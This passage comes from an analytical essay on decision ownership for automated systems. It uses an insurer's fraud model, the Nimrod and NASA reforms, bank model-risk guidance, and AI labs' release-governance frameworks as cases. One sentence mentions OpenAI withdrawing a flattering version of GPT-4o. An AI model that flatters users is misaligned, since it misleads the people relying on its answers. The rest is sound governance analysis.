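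Of the 10,287 people named as owners, 79% were not among their project's 100 most frequent contributors. Lulla and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate separation between writing code and being responsible for it. The insurer's policy intends the same separation, so a gap between the declared owner and the busiest person does not prove drift. They also found that reviews and approvals by declared owners jumped when a project adopted the file. Naming an owner seems to change what people do, although the study had no comparison group of projects without the file.

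Assigning work based on activity data can also send all of it to the same few experts. Meta later tested code reviewer suggestions that accounted for each candidate's workload, as *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes.

### What a supplier can see

The insurer built its own model, so one company holds all this evidence. At its smaller rival, the software supplier and the claims department each hold part of it:

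| Sign that a decision may have moved | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Many customers never change the default cut-off | The supplier |
| One customer's staff approve far faster than everybody else's | The supplier, if its platform records the clicks |
| Customers ask the help desk whether to refuse a claim | The supplier |
| An update changes the results for identical claims | The supplier, and the customer if it tests for this |
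| The owner signed after the change | The customer |
| Nobody opened the surveyor's report | The customer, if it keeps the report in its own files |
| The named owner cannot explain the cut-off | The customer |

A supplier can see patterns across many customers but little of how each one makes decisions. Approvals made within two seconds look alarming, but the reviewer may have read the file in another program. The contract may also forbid the supplier from reading customers' data, and a developer whose model runs on the customer's own computers may see nothing.

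The EU AI Act similarly divides duties between the provider that designs a system and the deployer that oversees its use. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines state that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. The paper argues that a regulator can verify whether the person has that ability no better than a client can.

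In the British recruitment cases, many suppliers had not designed or marketed their tools to make decisions, but employers used them that way. A supplier that compared approval times across its customers might have noticed this. The ICO expects people to be able to tell the two kinds of review apart, and asks for separate processes for providers and deployers.

### Decisions that stay off the record

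All of these measures depend on records, which people can avoid making. The data team might settle an exception by phone, share one login, or fill in a month's forms on the last Friday. A history that staff update by hand can also have gaps, as xAI's published record of Grok's prompts did.

An auditor can detect unrecorded changes by having the live system score the same 1,000 old claims every Monday. If 40 of them cross the cut-off one week, something in the software has changed. If the change history has no entry for that week, nobody recorded the change, though the test doesn't show who made it. The test also reveals updates that a supplier didn't announce. It can miss a narrow rule, such as one for a single postcode, unless the sample includes a claim from there. Language models may give different answers to the same text, so the auditor has to measure their normal variation first.

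The auditor can find individual exceptions by comparing payments with paperwork. If the model referred a claim and the company paid it without an investigator's report, somebody cleared it, whether or not they wrote that down.

Punishment makes the problem worse. If the head of the data team loses a bonus for every late form the audit finds, next year's forms will be on time, but people will make some of the decisions in conversation and leave them unrecorded. Most of the team's unrecorded changes were ordinary tuning, and the company learns more about them if people can safely admit to them. But deliberate concealment, like the deception of officials over Robodebt, calls for an investigation with powers that an internal auditor lacks.

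### What measuring costs

Tracing one change might take an hour and a half, so the sample of 40 takes about 60 hours. A sample four times as large would take 240 hours and would narrow the interval to between 17% and 30% if the share stayed at 22.5%. The insurer doesn't need the extra precision, because its owners decide a minority of the changes anywhere in the current interval of 12% to 38%. A larger sample would be worth the time if the first result were close to the share the board considered acceptable.

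Adding a little work to every case takes more time than it seems to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing with a system as well as for disagreeing, so that disagreeing doesn't take extra work. At ten seconds a claim, this would take the insurer's four reviewers 28 hours a week, almost a quarter of their time, and leave them 33 seconds for each claim instead of 43. The same source also suggests auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Asking for reasons on one claim in 20, chosen at random after the reviewer has decided, would take under an hour and a half a week.

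Automated tracing is cheap by comparison. Gilat and colleagues' system cost $0.63 per resource, not counting the one-off work of learning how the organisation keeps its records. At a similar cost per entry, it could produce a first list of the people involved in all 600 entries for about $380. The auditor would then need to find out which of them could have refused.

The hour with the claims director takes even less effort. If the director doesn't know that the cut-off has changed, the director can't have decided to change it. An insurer that can take only one measure should begin with this conversation.

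## How to return decisions to their owner or make the transfer official

Suppose the insurer's board learns from the audit that the claims director never knew about the lower cut-off. The board can restore the director's control, or it can openly give the decision to the data team, along with the duty to answer for it. Either would end an arrangement in which the director has to explain a number that the team chose. The fraud model settles dozens of questions, so the board can also divide them:

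| Question | Who knows more | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Sensible holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often should the team retrain the model? | Data team | Yes, within a day | Data team |
| Where should the cut-off lie, if weekly referrals stay between 250 and 400? | Each knows part of the answer | Future waits, but not past ones | Data team, with a right for the director to reverse it |
| Does one false item make a whole claim fraudulent? | Claims director | Hardly, once other insurers have heard about the customer | Claims director |

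### When to restore control and when to give it away

Aghion and Tirole expect a principal to keep the decisions she knows well from experience, because the agent's research then adds little. They also expect firms to centralise decisions such as advertising, which affect other departments, and leave purchasing or manufacturing to the division concerned. By that reasoning, the director should define fraud and the data team should schedule retraining.

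Their model can also show what the director loses by formally handing over a decision. Once the team holds the right to decide, the director can only make a suggestion when the team has found nothing. The two sides now investigate until:

Director: (1 − e)B = g_P′(E)

Team: (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e)

In the earlier worked example, B and b equal 1, and effort costs the director cE²/2 and the team e²/2. The conditions become 1 − e = cE and 1 − βE = e. Together they give βE = cE, and because c is larger than β, E must be 0 and e must be 1. The director stops investigating, the team always finds its favourite version, and the director receives α every time.

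| Director's net payoff | Interests fairly close (α = 0.6) | Interests far apart (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Director with time keeps the decision | 0.475 | 0.378 |
| Overloaded director keeps the decision | 0.563 | 0.240 |
| Team holds the decision | 0.600 | 0.200 |

A director does better by handing over the decision when interests are close and by keeping it when they are far apart, whether or not the director has time to investigate. The break-even value of α is about 0.42 for a director with time and 0.35 for an overloaded one. These figures make delegation look better than it is, because the model simplifies the effort of investigating and lets the team become certain fairly easily.

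The payoffs also leave out the customers. If an overloaded director hands over the decision, the team's favourite goes through every time instead of 81% of the time, and the director gains 0.037. If the harm to customers is more than about 0.2 each time the favourite goes through, the extra harm outweighs that gain. But the team's preferences are fixed in the model, and a new duty to answer for the decision could change them. A data team that has to explain waiting times to an ombudsman may start to prefer a version that delays fewer honest people.

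To make the transfer official, the board would therefore have to write down what the team now decides, within what limits and until when. It would also have to choose someone to question the team about both the model's accuracy and how honest customers are treated. The team should answer only for what it can change, which does not include the investigators' budget. If the director overrules the team on a particular change, the director should sign and explain that decision.

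Some owners have no right to give a decision away. A company can usually reassign its internal decisions, but a minister or agency head may need a new law to do so, as the judge in the humanities grants case made clear. The insurer stays liable to its customers no matter which employee decides.

### Letting the builder act and the owner reverse

Aghion and Tirole describe a middle ground between keeping a decision and giving it up, which they call contingent delegation. The agent can act without prior approval, and the principal can review the result afterwards and reverse it. Reversal does some damage of its own, so a sensible principal reverses only the choices that do more. Most of the agent's choices stand, so it keeps much of its incentive to search for good options.

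Suppose that in a year the data team makes ten changes that a fully informed director would have refused. Eight of them cost the company £10,000 each and two cost £100,000 each. Undoing a change costs £30,000 in testing and staff time, and for simplicity it recovers the whole loss. The director leaves the eight small ones alone and reverses the two large ones, if the director sees them:

| Situation | Yearly cost |
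|---|---|
| Director looks at every change | £140,000 |
| Director looks at half of them | £210,000 on average |
| Director never looks | £280,000 |
| Director looks at every change, but undoing one costs £120,000 | £280,000 |

If decisions are hard to reverse, the company is therefore as badly off as if their owner never looked at them. Aghion and Tirole compare this to impeachment, which lets a legislature take authority back from a president but is so difficult that it restrains presidents only in extreme cases.

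Reversing a decision also tends to get harder with time. Staff learn the new version, other software comes to depend on it, and a supplier may retire the old one. A builder can unintentionally make reversal harder by putting ten changes into one release, so that the owner can't undo one without losing the other nine. Reversal also seldom undoes all the effects. If the data team adds 200 referrals a week and the director reads a report every four weeks, 800 more customers will have had their payments held back before anyone can object. The insurer can then release the money, but some of those customers will already have waited up to four weeks for it.

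A director who owns a decision but never reviews it is harder to detect, because the record looks the same as if the director had agreed. The company could make each change expire after 30 days unless the director confirms it. The team would then have to get the director's attention, although a director with 50 changes to confirm would probably confirm them all unread. The arrangement suits frequent, small, reversible changes in limited numbers, but not a decision to stop paying someone's only income.

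### Remedies for each cause

A director who owns a dozen systems and has four hours a week for them can give each 20 minutes. Moving eight of them to other managers would give each remaining system an hour. As in the worked example, a director with more time would settle more decisions, but the team would do less research. That is a reason to spend the director's time on systems where customers have the most to lose or where the team's aims differ most from the company's.

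When a technical choice hides a policy decision, the owner needs a setting they can understand. The director may not know what a score of 80 means in practice, but can decide that the company should delay no more than 130 honest customers a week. The data team can then work out which score stays within that limit, and investigators' findings show whether it does. Only the director's account should be able to change the limit. Locking the score would protect much less, because the team could retrain the model and refer 500 customers a week instead of 300 with the score still at 80.

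The reviewers who have 43 seconds per claim need fewer claims to review. The company could have them examine only the 300 claims the model refers and a random sample of the rest, and stop describing the other payments as human decisions.

A smaller company that buys its fraud model has to become an intelligent customer. Haddon-Cave advised organisations to write rigorous contracts and remain intelligent customers when they outsource work, and warned that giving up control over thinking and decisions can be an irreversible mistake. For the insurer's smaller rival, which handles 104,000 claims a year, an analyst costing £80,000 a year would add about 77p per claim. For a company a tenth of that size, the same analyst would add about £7.70 per claim, so it would do better to share one with other small insurers.

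The analyst could become the new expert whose advice the director approves without understanding it. But the analyst gains nothing from the supplier's sales, so the analyst's aims are probably closer to the director's than the supplier's are. Aghion and Tirole similarly describe owners who delegate hard decisions to managers whose aims lie between the owners' and the workers'.

A checkpoint between pilot and routine use works best if the software enforces it. The insurer could have capped the fraud trial at 1,000 claims a week and given it an end date. To exceed the cap, the director would have had to say who handles complaints, who may clear a claim and who pays for the investigators. Exception rules can expire too. If each of the data team's 40 rules lapsed after a year unless the director renewed it, the renewals would take less than seven hours a year at ten minutes a rule. Rule 23, about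 the burst water main, might have come up for renewal while its author still worked there. Having a second person who could make repairs would also have weakened the power that the maintenance workers Crozier studied had over their factories.

A contract can limit the supplier's power to change the product. The rival insurer needs notice of each change, a copy of the logs and a way to leave. The notice period must be long enough for the insurer to test the change. If its analyst needs three weeks to test a new version on old claims, seven days' notice forces the director to decide before the results are in. If the old version stayed available for ninety days, the insurer could easily switch back. A small buyer may not have the power to negotiate such terms with a large supplier, but it can still avoid using the product for work it couldn't continue without the supplier.

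### Named duty holders after the Nimrod

Some institutions have tried such remedies after a disaster, but most of the evidence from them is weak. Haddon-Cave found it difficult to establish who had been responsible for what in the British Ministry of Defence before the Nimrod crash. He said the ministry had more safety committees and working parties than the United Nations. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, many of which aimed to clarify responsibility and simplify procedures.

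The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently of the people who run it. Under its rules, named commanders called duty holders are personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying they command. They sit at three levels, up to the head of each service. A duty holder must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and must stop the flying or refer the decision upwards if too much risk remains. Referral matters because a station commander can ground an aircraft but can't buy a new fleet.

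Haddon-Cave told a conference in 2013 that the authority was "well on the way to building a world-class organization". That doesn't settle whether the reforms worked, because they followed his own report and had begun only three years earlier. Accident figures don't settle it either, because Britain loses few military aircraft in any year and flew less in combat after leaving Afghanistan.

A better sign is that people in the new system have refused to fly. In April 2014 the RAF grounded the air cadets' gliders over doubts about their airworthiness, and it brought back a much smaller fleet over the following years. Thousands of teenagers missed the chance to fly, and nobody can tell whether the grounding prevented a death. But someone with the right to stop flying used that right when it was unpopular to do so.

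### Independent technical authority at NASA

Before the Challenger accident, NASA's booster manager imposed a constraint on launches and then waived it himself, flight after flight. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, the investigation board wanted an independent authority to have sole power to grant waivers from technical standards. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA put its chief engineer in charge of technical authority before shuttle flights resumed in 2005.

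The reform didn't stop foam from coming off the fuel tank. A large piece came off on the first flight, in July 2005, though it missed the shuttle. The reform's effect on decisions was clearer a year later, before the next launch, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared themselves "no go" because foam might damage the shuttle. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and decided to fly, and Discovery returned safely. Neither man had tried to block the launch after Griffin's decision, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged.

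One safe flight doesn't prove Griffin right, for the same reason that 24 safe flights didn't prove the O-rings safe. But in 2006 the objectors put their view on record and the formal owner of the decision overruled them knowingly and in public, whereas in 1986 the engineers' objection never reached the people with the authority to stop the launch.

### Owners, developers and validators in banks

American bank regulators addressed this drift in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The guidance gives a model's owner, normally the business unit that uses it, "ultimate accountability" for its use and performance (OCC, 2011). Other staff validate the model, and they generally should not have developed it or have a stake in the result. They need explicit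 authority to challenge developers and users, and control staff can restrict a model's use.

The guidance also addresses several of the insurer's problems. Banks should let only approved people change a model's code, and should log every change. When outsiders validate a model, someone inside the bank must be able to understand their work. When a bank buys a model, it should keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and plan for losing the supplier. The regulators doubted that users would challenge a model hard enough, because people seldom question results that favour them.

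A bank could satisfy much of this on paper and still fail. In January 2012 the Chief Investment Office of JPMorgan Chase had exceeded its limit on a standard measure of possible trading losses. One of the office's employees had developed a new model, and the bank's separate reviewers approved it while the office pressed them to hurry. The new model roughly halved the measured risk, which brought the office back within its limit. The bank's inquiry later found that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum where it should have used an average. The office's trades lost about $6 billion that year, though the model was only one of several causes. The pressure came from the model's owner, so checks on the builder alone would have missed it.

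In April 2026 the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps "effective challenge" by objective experts with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. Banks should still make clear who is responsible for developing, validating and monitoring each model, but the guidance drops the role of model owner. The standard for validation is its rigour, not how the bank arranges its departments. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, if it takes precautions such as limiting the use and telling the relevant people about the model's weaknesses.

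The new text is also weaker because it creates no enforceable standards. A bank that ignores it will face no supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The law firm Davis Polk describes this change as deliberate, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. Many in the industry had also found the old text too prescriptive. It is too early to judge whether banks will relax their checks or merely drop some paperwork.

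The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so banks have to rely on their general risk management for these systems. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a plan to ask for information about how banks use them. For now, the most detailed official account of who should own, build and check a model doesn't cover the systems whose instructions are easiest to change.

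### Who can stop the release of an AI model

The companies that develop the most capable AI models have written their own rules for deciding whether one is safe enough to release. These rules cover only the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons. In most companies they are also the clearest statement of who holds the decision:

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can intervene |
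|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, sometimes outside reviewers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval some decisions need |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names | The board, which can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind | Internal and external experts | An "appropriate governance function" | The framework names nobody |

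Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer jointly responsible for judging whether the company's assessment of a model's risks is adequate, and for the release plans that follow. The officer is a member of staff who also interprets the policy and oversees how the company carries it out. The procedure has no rule for disagreements between the two. The board and the trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it in advance if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

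Anthropic also lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a board member receives any report about the officer. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedure, but not whether its judgements were right. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The first dropped its promise to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The board approves such changes and the company publishes them, so this is a recorded decision, not drift. But a review of procedure alone would not test whether the new standard is good enough.

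Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) refers to the same rules for release decisions.

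OpenAI's board has a stronger position, at least formally. OpenAI (2025) says the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) is more sceptical, writing that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval.

Under contingent delegation, the chief executive acts and the board may reverse the decision. This works better when the company can withdraw what it released. OpenAI could begin withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within three days because the model ran on its own computers. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy and no board can recall it. A board that wants a say over such a release has to decide before the weights are published.

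OpenAI also separates approving a release from answering to regulators for it. An American subsidiary is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI, and an Irish subsidiary for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for European purposes. A European regulator could therefore question them about a release that the chief executive approved in California.

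Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an "appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before the company releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds. The same condition applies to high-risk uses inside Google. Google says it has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities at every level, but does not name a person or committee. In a separate report, Google (2026) names Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. A published commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and notes the limited accountability to outsiders. An outsider who wanted to question whoever accepted a risk would know which forum to ask about, but not who sits on it.

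All three frameworks let a company consider what its competitors have released. Anthropic then requires the board and the trust to approve. OpenAI promises to say publicly if it adjusts its safeguards and to keep them stronger than the competitor's. Like the insurer's policy, these are powers and promises on paper, and only a record of delayed or refused releases would show who decides in practice.

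### How the remedies fail

Companies often respond to unclear responsibility with a chart that lists who does the work, who answers for it, and whom to consult and inform. The insurer could draw one up quickly, but the chart alone wouldn't stop the data team from changing the cut-off. Charts seem to have more effect when software acts on them, as it did in the open-source projects that Lulla and colleagues studied. A chart that names five answerable people for one decision brings back the problem of many hands.

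Safety documents can go the same way. Haddon-Cave used "paper safety" for a culture in which diagrams and presentations replace looking at the aircraft. He complained that safety cases were obscure and ignored the equipment's age, and he wanted to rename them "Risk Cases". He also cited the Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman, who thought that people feel less responsible the more rules they have to follow. The insurer's director, if required to sign a 60-page report on every new version of the fraud model, will probably read less of it than of a single page about waiting customers.

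Naming an owner who has no time or power does more harm than naming nobody, because it adds a second person to blame, above the investigator, while the data team goes on deciding. The company can test for this by asking whether the owner has ever refused anything and whether the refusal held. The OCC suggested a similar test in 2011, which was to judge model validators' influence by how often banks had changed a model because of their findings. An owner who has refused nothing in two years may have an excellent team, so the company should also check whether the owner could have found out about a bad proposal.

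Control also slows work down. Spending half an hour on each of the year's 600 changes would take the director 300 hours, or about eight weeks. Reviewing only the 60 that fall outside agreed limits would take 30 hours. Delay also harms claimants, because a rule that wrongly holds up flood claims stays in force until the director gets to it.

The insurer could reduce that cost by letting the data team release honest customers' money at once and tell the director the next day, while still requiring a signature before the team holds back more payments. The company would have to accept that some fraudsters would be paid before the director read the report, but the director could cap that loss in pounds.
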